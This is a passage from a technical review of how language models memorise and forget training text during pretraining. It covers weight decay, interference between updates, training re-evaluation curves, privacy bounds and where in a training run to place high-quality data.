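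If successes occur independently and at a constant rate throughout training, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution. They followed it closely, both with and without deduplication. *Pythia* therefore advises developers that moving sensitive text to the beginning or end of training won't prevent memorisation. Lesci and colleagues recommend putting such text early, but they attribute the disagreement to the different measures and statistics used.

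The Poisson test isn't very sensitive to a gradual trend. If the average rose steadily from 9 successes per batch at the start of training to 11 at the end, the variance of the counts would be about 10.3 instead of 10, which would be hard to see in a plot. The test could therefore have missed a small advantage for recent text, but not a large one. So the disagreement must have another explanation, most likely repetition.

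### Often-repeated and rarely seen texts

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) treated repeated and rare texts separately. Among passages that the finished Pythia models could complete word for word, they called a text "recited" if its 32-token continuation occurs more than five times in the deduplicated data and "recollected" if it occurs five times or fewer. They added two control groups, divided the same way, of texts that the finished model could not complete. Each of the four groups had 32 texts, excluding code and repetitive patterns.

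They wanted to know which parts of each training step lowered the loss on a given text and which raised it. A step's update is the sum of several parts: one from each sequence in the batch, one from weight decay, and one from the running average of earlier gradients. For each part,

change in the text's loss = −(sensitivity × size × alignment)

Sensitivity is how steeply the text's loss changes as the weights move. Size is how far this part of the update moves the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the direction that lowers the text's loss fastest. It is 1 when the two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposite.

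With a sensitivity of 5 and a step of size 0.01, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.015, and an alignment of −0.02 raises it by 0.001. If the alignment is zero, the loss doesn't change, however far the weights move. The parts add up to the exact change in loss because the method averages the text's gradient along the whole step instead of measuring it only at the start.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, which the researchers studied most closely, size and sensitivity followed similar trends in all four groups, but alignment differed much more. For most of training, the update from a recited text had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that text, compared with about 0.25 for recollected texts and 0.18 for the controls. Training on a memorised text therefore moved the weights more directly towards reproducing it.

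From step 256 onwards, updates from other data had a negative alignment with recited texts, which grew more negative until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against these texts, so the model was constantly losing them and needed further copies to restore them. For recollected texts, the alignment with updates from other data stayed close to zero. Eichin and colleagues conclude that the model stores recollected texts in directions that other updates barely change, so they last without needing to be restored.

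In the insertion experiments, Wei and colleagues found that models began to forget even texts with 256 copies once the copies stopped, which supports the first half of this account. The second half is harder to judge. The researchers chose the recollected texts because the finished model could still complete them, which excluded any rare text that other updates had overwritten. The measurements may explain why these texts survived, but they don't show that rare texts usually do. The control texts also had near-zero alignment with other data, so a lack of interference from other updates is not enough for a model to memorise a text.

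### Losses in the lower layers

The same calculation can be done separately for each of a model's layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the memorised texts were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, closest to the input, and their own updates also had the highest alignment there. When Eichin and colleagues grouped the weights by type, the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token position separately, contributed most to that alignment.

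Recited texts suffered most of their damage in the same place, the lowest four layers. Updates from other data opposed them there, especially late in training, and weight decay did so throughout. This opposition was much weaker for recollected texts, and weight decay's share of it fell to about zero in the second half of training. The model therefore seems to learn and lose repeated passages in largely the same layers.

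Larger models had less of this damage in their lower layers. In the largest models tested, weight decay even helped slightly on average. This may be one reason larger models retain more, besides having more weights per training token.

These measurements show where updates affect the loss, which is not quite the same as where the model stores the text. The input embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token, changed more than any other part of the model, but setting the selected embedding weights to zero damaged the model's general predictions as much as its memorised texts. Zeroing a very small set of weights elsewhere removed the memorised texts with little other damage, which is better evidence that the method finds weights the model needs to reproduce them.

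### Predicting memorisation at step 10,000

If the differences between the groups are real, they should help predict which texts the finished model will have memorised. Eichin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on measurements from a single checkpoint and tested it on texts the classifier had not been trained on. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through the run, it classified 90.6% of the texts correctly using both the loss and the new measurements, compared with 84.4% using the loss alone and 75.0% using the new measurements alone. Accuracy using both peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000.

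The gap between 84.4% and 90.6% is only eight of the 128 texts. Adding the new measurements helped more in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where it raised accuracy at step 10,000 from 77.3% to 88.3%. Half of the test texts were memorised, which makes the task much easier than searching real training data. If one text in 100 were memorised and a classifier correctly labelled 90% of both memorised and unmemorised texts, only about one in 12 of the texts it flagged would be memorised.

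The loss on recited texts had separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected texts had done so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model was correctly predicting more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised texts, almost double its score on the controls. The researchers take this accuracy as a sign that much memorisation happens early.

But the model can't have memorised a text it has not yet trained on. By step 1,000 it had gone through only about 1% of the dataset, so a text with one copy had a 1% chance of having appeared, and a text with five copies had a 5% chance. Even at step 10,000, those chances were only about 10% and 41%. For the recollected group, the early separation must therefore come almost entirely from something other than memorisation. These texts may follow common patterns or closely resemble other passages in the data. If so, the classifier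 is partly detecting texts that will be easy to memorise later. Recited texts can have hundreds of copies, so the model could have memorised some of those early on.

The released Pythia checkpoints don't include the optimiser's running averages, so Eichin and colleagues left out the average of past gradients and estimated the average of their squares from 256 sequences. They also simulated one update at each checkpoint, adding the chosen texts to a batch, instead of tracing the updates made during the original training. Their results therefore describe what training on a text would have done at each stage.

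They also could not reproduce 10–20% of the completions that an earlier search had listed as memorised. Only a few tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

### Texts that disappear and return

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) chose texts from early in training and followed them forward, rather than starting from what the finished model had memorised. They used Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, which both have a public data order. They kept only texts that occurred once and that compression software could shrink by no more than a fifth, which excludes most repetitive material. At each checkpoint they gave the model 32 tokens from each text and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the original.

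This edit distance went up and down for individual texts, but it had no overall trend between steps 10,000 and 43,000 of Pythia-1B's training. Improvements were about as common as losses. The model later recalled some texts it had apparently forgotten, even though it had not trained on them again.

Duan and colleagues then studied texts that the step-10,000 model could not complete but a slightly later checkpoint could. They made 200 copies of the earlier model, added a little random noise to each copy's weights, and kept the best completion of each text. This recovered many of the missing texts, while sampling 200 answers from the unaltered model did not. Adding noise did not recover texts that the model had never memorised or had not yet trained on. The missing texts also had a lower loss than those texts, so a loss test could have detected them without the added noise.

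The experiment gives strong evidence that a model can retain some memory of a text it fails to complete, but weaker evidence about how common forgetting is. The great majority of the texts were not memorised at either of the first two checkpoints, so the average could stay flat even if the model lost most of the few it had memorised. The comparison also begins at step 10,000, so it misses any loss before then. The filter for repeats removed only matches of at least 30 tokens, so reworded copies could have remained. One of the published examples is a website disclaimer, a kind of text that other sites often carry in slightly different wording.

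Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, traced some returns to later training data. Their evidence comes from fine-tuning, not pretraining. They fine-tuned the finished 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They had inserted email addresses from the public archive of the energy company Enron into the passages, with each address occurring once in the dataset. They trained in batches of eight 128-token blocks, with a learning rate that rose to 0.00002 over 500 steps and then fell to zero. At each saved checkpoint, they gave the model 25,000 random ten-token prompts from the web and searched its output for the addresses.

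The model forgot some addresses and memorized others throughout training. Some forgotten addresses became extractable again when later data shared short runs of tokens with them. For instance, john.smith@enron.com might be extractable again after the model trained on other text containing "john".

Borkar and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap on a different group of 177 addresses, which the model did not reproduce at first but did at a later checkpoint. They went back to the preceding checkpoint, removed the text that matched the names in the addresses, and repeated the training up to the later checkpoint. Afterward, only 10 of the addresses were still extractable. Any change to the data can affect which addresses are extractable. In a smaller test with four addresses, training on a fresh selection of text made them extractable in only 36% of trials. Removing the matching text still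 had a much larger effect than that baseline would predict.

However, the training ran for three epochs, so from the second epoch on, a filter that removes matching names would also remove the passage containing the address itself. Part of the filter's effect may therefore come from removing another exposure to the address. For the forgotten addresses, the evidence shows only a correlation between their return and overlapping text. Random prompts can also easily miss an address that the model could still produce. The results suggest that training on later data can let an extraction test recover an address it had missed, but not that this training restores information the weights had completely lost.

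### Which texts each study followed

Eichin and colleagues found that most memorisation forms early and stays, while Lesci and colleagues found that models forget most of their early data. Both findings can be right because the researchers tracked different texts.

| Study | Texts | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Lesci and colleagues | About 100 sequences from each 1,000 steps | At random |
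| *Pythia* | Sequences the finished model completes exactly | By their survival to the end |
| Eichin and colleagues | 64 memorised texts and 64 controls | By whether the finished model completes them |
| Duan and colleagues | Complex texts from early in training | By complexity and by having no long repeat |

Studying only the passages that a model retains at the end of training makes its memory look more stable than it is. If a model had memorised 1,000 passages by step 10,000 and lost 900 of them by the end, tracing the remaining 100 back from the finished model would show that all of them were memorised early and retained. A random sample of the passages memorised by step 10,000 would show that about 90% were forgotten.

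Repetition explains most of the remaining difference between the results of *Pythia* and those of Lesci and colleagues. Duan and colleagues found that most memorised content consists of repeated sequences. If a passage has 50 copies scattered at random through a run, the last one will on average come about 2% before the end. Knowing that the model trained on one copy at step 3,000 is therefore almost useless for working out how long it has gone without the passage. Extractable texts should then come from all parts of training about equally, as they did in *Pythia*, even if the model forgets every copy at the same rate. A random sample like that of Lesci and colleagues consists largely of text without exact copies, so forgetting is much easier to see.

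The two pieces of advice about sensitive text can be reconciled in the same way. Moving a private document to the start of training should reduce how much of it the finished model retains, if the document appears only there. The move will have little effect on a passage that also appears on dozens of web pages elsewhere in the data.

It is less clear what happens to the few texts that a model memorises after one or two exposures. Lesci and colleagues measured averages, which could hide a few lasting memories among thousands of forgotten texts. Eichin and colleagues studied only the memories that lasted. To find out how many last, researchers would have to list the rare texts a model can complete just after training on them, then test every text on that list at later checkpoints, measuring both loss and extraction.

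## Theory: how weight decay and later updates remove earlier ones

Two processes can remove what a model learned from a text. Weight decay shrinks whatever earlier updates added to the weights. Interference occurs when later updates move the weights to suit other texts, which can undo an earlier change. The effect of weight decay follows exactly from the AdamW formula, but interference depends on the data, so researchers study it with simplified models.

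### The final weights as a sum of decayed updates

Write uₜ for the gradient part of the AdamW step, m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε). The update is then

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ

Starting from the initial weights θ₀, the first two steps give

θ₁ = (1 − η₁λ) θ₀ − η₁u₁

θ₂ = (1 − η₂λ)(1 − η₁λ) θ₀ − (1 − η₂λ) η₁u₁ − η₂u₂

The first update is still there after the second step, but multiplied by (1 − η₂λ). Each later step multiplies it by another such factor. To write the result as an average, define xᵢ = −uᵢ/λ. After T steps, the final weights are the sum of all the terms cᵢxᵢ, plus what is left of θ₀, where

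cᵢ = ηᵢλ · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − η_Tλ)

The coefficient of θ₀ is the product of all T shrink factors. That coefficient and the cᵢ sum to 1, so the trained weights are a weighted average of the initial weights and the rescaled updates. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) introduced this view of AdamW.

The coefficient has two parts. The factor ηᵢλ reflects how large the update was when the model made it, and the product is the share that has survived since. Because 1 − x is close to e⁻ˣ when x is small, the surviving share is approximately

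e^(−λΛ)

where Λ, the cumulative learning rate, is the sum of the learning rates of all later steps. Two updates with the same Λ behind them have decayed equally, even if one is many more steps old.

At a constant learning rate, an update falls to 1/e of its size, or 37%, after 1/(ηλ) steps. This number is the memory length of the average. To compare runs of different lengths, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, divide it by the total number of steps. A run over D tokens in batches of B tokens has D/B steps, so the normalised memory length is

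τ = B / (ηλD)

The memory is as long as the whole run if τ is 1 and covers about a tenth of the run if τ is 0.1.

The learning rate η and weight decay λ enter τ only as the product ηλ. Wang and Aitchison proved that their effect depends almost entirely on this product in networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Two runs on such a network give identical outputs throughout if ηλ matches at every step, the first learning rate is the same fraction of the initial weights' size, and the small constant ε is scaled to match. Language models are only partly invariant to this rescaling.

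The same researchers trained a 124-million-parameter language model for about four epochs on a quarter, a half and all of a web-text dataset. The best value of λ fell as the dataset grew, while the best memory length, counted in epochs, hardly changed. Following this rule means lengthening the memory in proportion to the data. If a developer instead leaves λ at the usual 0.1 and trains for longer, τ shrinks and the early updates make up less of the final weights.

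### A run of 100,000 steps

With a peak learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, ignoring warm-up, the memory length is 33,333 steps, so τ is one third. At a constant learning rate, Λ for the first update is 30, and the update keeps e⁻³ of its size, or about 5%. With linear decay to zero, the average learning rate is half the peak, so Λ is 15 and the first update keeps e⁻¹·⁵, or about 22%.

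Lowering the learning rate therefore protects old updates but makes new ones smaller. The last column of the table combines the two effects by multiplying each update's surviving share by the learning rate at the time of the update, measured as a fraction of the peak rate. At a constant rate, this equals the surviving share.

| Point in the run | Surviving share, constant rate | Surviving share, linear decay | Weight in the final model, linear decay |
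|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 22% | 22% |
| 25% | 11% | 43% | 32% |
| 42% | 18% | 61% | 35% |
| 75% | 47% | 91% | 23% |
| 90% | 74% | 99% | 10% |
| End | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Under linear learning-rate decay, the most heavily weighted updates come about 42% of the way through the run, because earlier ones have decayed more and later ones were smaller to begin with. In general, the peak comes a fraction 1 − √τ of the way through, provided τ is below 1, so a τ of 0.1 would put it at 68%. As λ approaches zero, the updates no longer decay and their coefficients take the shape of the learning-rate schedule.

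Jagielski and colleagues cut an image classifier's learning rate to a tenth of its value at the 60th epoch. The model forgot examples inserted just before the cut much more slowly than examples inserted just after it. The earlier examples had produced updates at ten times the learning rate used after the cut.

### Measured forgetting is faster than weight decay

Bordt and colleagues turned the decay formula into a bound. If η̄ is the average learning rate since an update, the surviving share is at most ε once the number of steps since then reaches

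ln(1/ε) / (λη̄)

In the example with a constant rate, an update takes about 153,500 steps to shrink to 1% of its original size, which is longer than the run.

This bound applies to an update, and a model could forget a text sooner or later than the bound implies. To compare the two, the researchers took their 124-million-parameter model just after it had trained on the inserted benchmark questions. They continued training it with four values of λ and kept everything else the same. They measured forgetting by the loss gap between held-back questions and those inserted 144 times.

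Stronger weight decay made the model forget faster, as the formula implies. The researchers followed forgetting over 120 steps at the strongest setting and over 62,500 steps at a λ of 0.1. Only λ differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that weight decay contributes to forgetting. But the strongest setting is a poor guide to normal training, because decay that removes one update within about a hundred steps also removes the older updates that gave the model its general ability.

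At all four settings, the model lost its advantage on the questions faster than the updates decayed. The researchers calculated that even the initial weights had not decayed completely by the end of the model's original run, which used 15 times the Chinchilla amount of data, and every later update keeps a larger share than the initial weights do. The updates from the benchmark questions were therefore still partly present when the accuracy advantage disappeared, so something other than weight decay must have cancelled their effect.

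The model also forgot when the researchers trained it without weight decay. In that case there are no shrink factors, so every update stays in the sum at full size.

Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate forgetting in training runs too large for them to repeat. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. In Meta's Llama 3 405B, the same was true of the first 10%, assuming a λ of 0.1. They conclude that these models have probably forgotten the data from those periods.

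An estimate of how much an update has decayed is more reliable than the conclusion that the model has forgotten the data behind it. A model may lose nearly all of the update that first taught it a country's capital but still know the capital, because it kept relearning the fact from other documents. An early text also changes the weights at which all later gradients are computed, so it can still affect the final model through those gradients after its own update has decayed. The estimate is most convincing as evidence of forgetting when a text occurs once and has little in common with the rest of the data.

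*Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate decay rate for each weight during training, instead of using one rate for all of them. It outperformed fixed decay on a stream of handwritten characters whose labels kept changing. The method worked less well when applied to every layer than to the last layer only, so it is not yet clear whether it would help in a large language model.

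### Interference from other batches

Whether a later batch damages an earlier text depends first on the directions of their gradients. For a small step of plain gradient descent on a batch b, the loss on an earlier text z changes by about

−η (gradient for z · gradient for b)

The dot in the middle denotes the dot product of the two gradients, which has the same sign as the alignment Eichin and colleagues measured in the Pythia models. If the product is negative, training on b worsens the model's prediction of z.

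A text can still be forgotten when the alignment is zero, because this approximation ignores the curvature of the loss. Once the weights are at the point where the loss on a text is lowest, a change in almost any direction raises it. One small change raises it very little, but a long series of them can move the weights far from that point.

Bergsma and colleagues study these effects in a model with a single weight. The loss on batch t is

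½h(θ − θ*ₜ)²

where θ*ₜ is the value of the weight that suits the batch best and h is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises on either side. One step of plain gradient descent then gives

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh) θₜ + ηhθ*ₜ

This has the same form as the AdamW average, with h in place of λ. Each batch moves the weight towards the value that is best for that batch, which shrinks the contribution of every earlier batch by the factor 1 − ηh. Interference therefore causes decay even when λ is zero. The averaging problem described earlier, in which each step multiplied the difference between two runs by 1 − 2η, is the case h = 2.

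Adding weight decay to the same step changes the factor to 1 − η(h + λ). If the learning rate is small, forgetting in this simple model is at least as fast as it would be under weight decay alone, which matches the results of Bordt and colleagues. With h = 1 and λ = 0.1, the memory lasts one-eleventh as long as it would with weight decay alone.

A real network's loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, so some of what the network learns from a text should fade quickly and some slowly. Together, these fast and slow exponential decays produce forgetting that is rapid at first and then levels off. This might explain why the insertion experiments showed that pattern but did not establish a single equation for it. The explanation is less straightforward for AdamW, which divides each gradient by its typical size and so partly evens out the differences in curvature.

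Bergsma and colleagues give another reason why a model can forget a batch whose update is still in the weights. The best value of one weight for a given batch depends on the model's current weights. Early in training, the gradient may lead towards one low point of the batch's loss, but by the end of training a different low point may be nearest. The old update then moves the weights towards values that no longer help with that batch.

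They describe this drift with a number r, the batch's best value at the time of the update divided by its best value at the end. If r is 1, nothing has moved. If r is negative, the old update now pushes the wrong way. The final model's loss on the batch is

½h (contribution of all other updates + (cκr − 1) θ*)²

where c is the update's coefficient, κ is a positive scale factor that comes from AdamW, and θ* is the batch's best value at the end of training. Suppose the other updates add up to zero and cκ is 0.3, which is far larger than any single update would have in practice. With r at 1, the old update cuts the loss to 49% of what it would be otherwise. With r at −0.5, the same update raises it to 132%. A high coefficient is therefore not enough for the model to retain a batch.

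In this account, drift builds up over the remaining steps with the product of the learning rate and the curvature, so it affects the earliest batches most. The researchers did not measure r directly in a language model, but inferred the drift because finished models retained early batches less well than the coefficients alone would suggest.

### How often an item must recur

Weight decay and interference both wear down what a model has learned, and further exposures build it up again. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, calculate where the balance lies. They give each item a strength between 0 and 1. When the item appears, its strength moves a fraction g of the way towards 1. After every step, whether or not the item appeared, forgetting removes a fraction d of its strength. If the item appears at random in a fraction p of the steps, its average strength settles at

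(1 − d)gp / (d + (1 − d)gp)

The numerator is the rate of rebuilding, which competes with the rate of forgetting in the denominator. The item reaches half strength when the two are equal, at

p = d / ((1 − d)g)

In the 100,000-step example at a constant learning rate, weight decay removes 0.003% of an update per step. If each exposure closes 1% of the remaining gap to full strength, an item must recur about once every 333 steps to stay at half strength. An item that appears ten times as often settles at 91% of full strength, and one that appears a tenth as often settles at 9%. Interference would increase the loss per step, d, so an item would have to recur more often to stay at half strength.

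This threshold is gradual. Far below it, average strength falls in proportion to frequency but never reaches zero. The "learnability threshold" that Chang and colleagues proposed is instead a strict cut-off.

Items in a real network share weights. For a linear model, Gao and colleagues proved that the same formula applies to each direction in the weights, with p replaced by a measure of how strongly the data as a whole uses that direction. For example, many different texts can reinforce a common grammatical pattern, but no other text reinforces the exact wording of a page that appears once. If language models behave similarly, they should retain what a rare text shares with other texts longer than what is unique to it.

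One experiment tested the balance in a small nonlinear network that learned 512 associations between inputs and labels. It varied weight decay and the frequency of selected associations over 140 runs of 600 steps. An association counted as retained if the network gave the correct label a probability of at least one half. When weight decay shrank the weights by 1.2% per step, making the selected associations 3.4 times as frequent raised retention of the rare ones from 1% to 82%. That decay is 400 times as strong as in the 100,000-step example, but the runs were so short that the normalised memory length τ was about 0.14, not far from the example's one third.

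The extra exposures made little difference when weight decay was absent or at its strongest. Without weight decay, the network retained the associations anyway. At the strongest setting, it forgot them faster than the exposures could rebuild them.

In a further 120 runs, every association appeared the same number of times, but the researchers moved the extra copies of the selected ones to different parts of training. Without weight decay, placing these copies late instead of early raised the average probability of the correct label by only 0.02. With decay of 1.2% per step, it raised the average from 0.42 to 0.72. The average for the other associations fell from 0.51 to 0.14, partly because the late copies took up space in the final batches.

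The formula predicted the direction of these effects much better than their size. According to the formula, when weight decay is weak, doubling it should roughly double the frequency an item needs. In the network, the required frequency rose with about the third power of weight decay, so doubling the decay would increase it about eightfold. Weight decay alone also predicted the network's probabilities better than the ratio of reinforcement to forgetting did. The result is good evidence that repetition and forgetting compete, but the formula should not be used to calculate how many copies a language model needs.

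### Privacy bounds and cases with no forgetting

Researchers working on differential privacy have proved limits on how much a model can reveal about an early example. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by no more than a fixed amount. To achieve it, developers limit the size of each example's gradient and add random noise at every training step.

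When two runs differ in one early example and then train on the same data, a gradient step never moves their weights further apart if the loss is smooth and convex (shaped like a single bowl) and the learning rate is small enough. Each step also adds fresh noise. In the simplest case, the difference between the runs stays the same while the variance of the noise grows in proportion to k, the number of later steps. The squared difference divided by the variance therefore falls as 1/k, and this ratio limits how well anyone can tell the runs apart.

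Feldman and colleagues introduced this argument in 2018 as "privacy amplification by iteration". It requires the developer to release only the final weights, since a checkpoint saved just after the example would have much less noise masking its effect. The bound that Jagielski and colleagues proved for the averaging problem also falls as 1/k, but in their proof the random choice of later examples replaces the added noise.

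The same reasoning limits the total leakage from a long run. Earlier bounds grew indefinitely with the number of steps. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) proved that when the loss is smooth and convex and the weights stay within a bounded region, leakage stops growing after an initial period.

These theorems do not cover language models, whose losses are not convex and which are normally pretrained without added noise. With a non-convex loss, an early example can determine which of several minima the model ends up in, and later data may never move it out. The outlier in Jagielski and colleagues' clustering problem had this effect. Such an example could still have its full effect on the final model after its own update had decayed to nothing.

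Training with added noise can still permanently retain information about an example. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final weights reveal as much as all the intermediate checkpoints together. At each step, the gradient computes the best possible statistical test of whether the model used a particular example and adds the result to a running total encoded in the weights. Later steps preserve that total, so none of this evidence is lost.

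Annamalai's example shows only that no proof can guarantee forgetting for every possible loss. It uses a loss that no one would choose to train a useful model. When researchers attacked the final weights of models trained with noise and ordinary losses, they usually found less leakage than the theoretical maximum.

A guarantee may still be possible under extra conditions. *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) gives bounds that level off as training continues, including when the loss is non-convex. These bounds apply to a version of the algorithm that moves the weights back into a bounded region whenever they leave it. The algorithm Annamalai analysed has no such restriction, which probably explains why the results differ.

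## Re-testing the finished model: the effect of the learning-rate schedule

Researchers who have a finished model and its training data in the original order can look for forgetting without inserting texts or comparing checkpoints. They run the model over the training batches from first to last and record the loss on each. If the order was random, a clear slope in the losses must come from when the model trained on each batch.

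Bergsma and colleagues produced about 600 of these training re-evaluation curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters and 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. In symbols, a curve is

L(t) = loss on batch t, using the final weights θ_T

Lesci and colleagues followed each stretch of Pythia's data through many checkpoints. A re-evaluation curve uses only the final checkpoint, so it can't show when the model forgot a batch. It also can't show whether a batch's loss is low because the batch changed the model a lot at the time or because later training undid little of that change.

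### Why the last batches are often not the best retained

The clearest example is a 610-million-parameter model whose learning rate stayed at its peak until 70% of the way through training and then dropped to 1% of the peak. After the drop, the loss on new text fell steadily, but the re-evaluation curve was lowest just before the drop and rose afterwards. The finished model had therefore retained the last 30% of its data less well than the data just before it.

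Both parts of the AdamW coefficient explain this. Batches just before the drop produced full-sized updates, and later training undid little of them because the cumulative learning rate over the rest of the run was only 0.3% of that of a whole run at the peak rate. Updates from batches after the drop had little time to fade, but they were only about a hundredth of the size to begin with.

With linear decay to zero, the curve reached its lowest point near the end of training, then rose over the last steps. In another run, the learning rate fell to zero and rose again several times. The curve returned to its baseline whenever the learning rate was zero, and its dips were shallower early in training.

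For a given schedule, the curve's shape depended mainly on τ, the memory length of the weight average as a fraction of the training run. Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately, and the curves matched whenever τ did. A larger τ moved the lowest point earlier. Curves with the same τ matched even between models of 111 million and 3.3 billion parameters, whose training compute differed by a factor of a thousand. Large changes to AdamW's running averages of gradients hardly affected the shape.

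Tokens per parameter affected the depth of the dip more than its position. When the researchers trained a 111-million-parameter model on 64 times as much data at the same τ, the lowest point moved slightly later and the dip became shallower. This agrees with the insertion experiments, in which an inserted text had a smaller lasting effect when the model trained on more data.

The dip did not depend on weight decay. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with λ = 0 had nearly the same curve as one trained with λ = 0.001, which fits the results of Bordt and colleagues.

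### Predicting the curve before training

A developer who wants to use the curve to arrange the data needs it before the run, not after. Bergsma and colleagues predict its shape with

predicted loss = 1 − c(t)^p · t^m

In this formula, t is the fraction of training completed when the model used the batch, from 0 to 1. The coefficient c(t) is the weight of that batch's update in the final model, and it depends only on the learning rate and weight decay. The loss is scaled so that 1 is the baseline for forgotten batches and lower values mean better retention. The exponent p, which the researchers fixed at 0.5, controls how strongly differences in c affect the loss. The exponent m controls how heavily the formula discounts early batches. It represents the drift described earlier, in which an old update stops lowering the loss on its own batch because the rest of the model has changed.

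The table shows the effect of m in the example of 100,000 steps with linear decay to zero, where the coefficients alone peak 42% of the way through. It gives the predicted fall below the baseline, c^0.5 · t^m, for three illustrative values of m, with c scaled to 1 at its peak.

| Point in the run | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 96% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 81% | 60% | 26% |
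| 90% | 53% | 48% | 35% |
| End | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best-retained batch comes 72% of the way through the run when m is 1, and 89% of the way through when m is 4. It never comes at the very end, where the learning rate is zero.

The researchers estimated m from τ and the tokens per parameter, using a power law fitted only to their smallest models. The value of m was larger for runs with a shorter memory and for those with more tokens per parameter. The predicted curves for models up to 3.3 billion parameters had a correlation of about 98% with the measured ones. In a test on 610-million-parameter models, a single fixed m gave a correlation of 84%, so adjusting m for each run matters. But correlation ignores scale, and the formula predicts where the dip lies, not how deep it is. The formula also works best on the schedule it was fitted to. The version fitted to linear decay reached 94% on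 cosine runs, while a separate fit reached 98%.

One comparison directly supports the discount for early batches. Bergsma and colleagues trained two 3.9-billion-parameter models on the same data with identical settings, one starting from random weights and the other from a model that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. The coefficients c were the same in both runs, but only the pretrained model's curve followed them closely. The other model had lost much more of its early data. This fits the drift explanation, because a network that starts from random weights changes far more during training.

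### Placing good data in different tenths of training

Many developers save their best data for the end of pretraining. That may be the wrong place for it if the finished model better retains data from another part of the run. To test this, Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of which came from a mixture rich in computer code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code mixture in a different tenth of training, and measured the loss on held-out text from that mixture.

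Under all three schedules, the best tenth of training for the good data was the one where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. When the learning rate dropped suddenly, that tenth came before the drop. With linear decay to zero, it was the last tenth, because the curve rose only in the final steps and the average over the whole tenth was still the lowest. Whether to put good data last therefore depends on the schedule and the amount of data. A developer with a smaller amount of good data would do better to finish using it shortly before training ends.

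In each schedule, only one position for the code, the best tenth of training, gave a lower loss than spreading it evenly throughout. A developer who guesses the position is therefore likely to do worse than one who mixes the code evenly into the data.

The advantage also appeared in a larger model, with 3.9 billion parameters, whose learning rate had already fallen to zero. The researchers raised the rate again and trained the model on 18 billion more tokens, placing 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics either halfway through or at the end. Placing them halfway through worked slightly better at all three peak learning rates tested.

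But at the highest of those rates, even the halfway placement left the model worse on held-out mathematics than before the extra training. In this run, which also had the deepest dip in its re-evaluation curve, the model retained its recent training text best but learned the least from it that carried over to new text. Low loss on old training text does not necessarily mean useful knowledge, so Bergsma and colleagues warn against using the depth of the dip to choose between schedules or learning rates. The curve is still a good guide to position within one run.

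### Three steps at the end of Llama 3 405B

The same reasoning may explain a puzzling result from Meta. The company tried ending Llama 3's training with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The 8-billion-parameter model improved a lot, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not improve.

Bergsma and colleagues point to the larger model's learning-rate schedule, in which the rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens. At 16 million tokens per batch, that is about three steps. The learning rates for those steps add up to at most 0.0000024, less than a hundredth of a single step at the peak rate of 0.0003 used in the earlier example. On this account, the model barely learned anything from the problems, rather than learning and then forgetting them.

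The arithmetic on the size of the updates is hard to dispute, but the larger model may also have had less to gain, since it was presumably much better at these problems already. Testing the learning-rate explanation would require repeating the final phase at a higher rate, and nobody has reported doing so.

Two other recipes fit the predictions. Feng and colleagues found that their high-quality data worked best when used for the last 40% of training, and the developers of OLMo 2 13B used theirs for the last 5.7%. Both periods lie in the dips that the formula predicts from the published settings. However, these explanations also came after the results were known, and a dip near the end of training would fit most recipes that put good data late.

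### A finished model with no visible slope

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same kind of test and found that perplexity was about the same for early and late training data. They trained GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 490 million tokens of web text and other documents, then computed the finished model's perplexity on samples from successive parts of that data.

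Long training can't be the reason, because the model was trained on only a third of a token per parameter, whereas the shortest runs of Bergsma and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter. Training took about 830 steps, with 576 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch. The model had hardly begun to learn English. Its average perplexity was 304, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 304 equally likely tokens.

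A small effect is more plausible. With the researchers' reported peak learning rate of 0.0006 and cosine schedule, the learning rates for all the steps after the first batch add up to about 0.27. At the usual λ of 0.1, weight decay would have removed less than 3% of the first batch's update. Later batches could still have interfered with that update, but there was little time for this.

The measure was also coarse, since the test covered about 4,800 sequences, one hundredth of the training data. If each point on the graph stood for a hundredth of the run, it would average only 48 sequences, and ordinary differences between passages could easily hide a gentle slope. The flat line is therefore weak evidence against forgetting.

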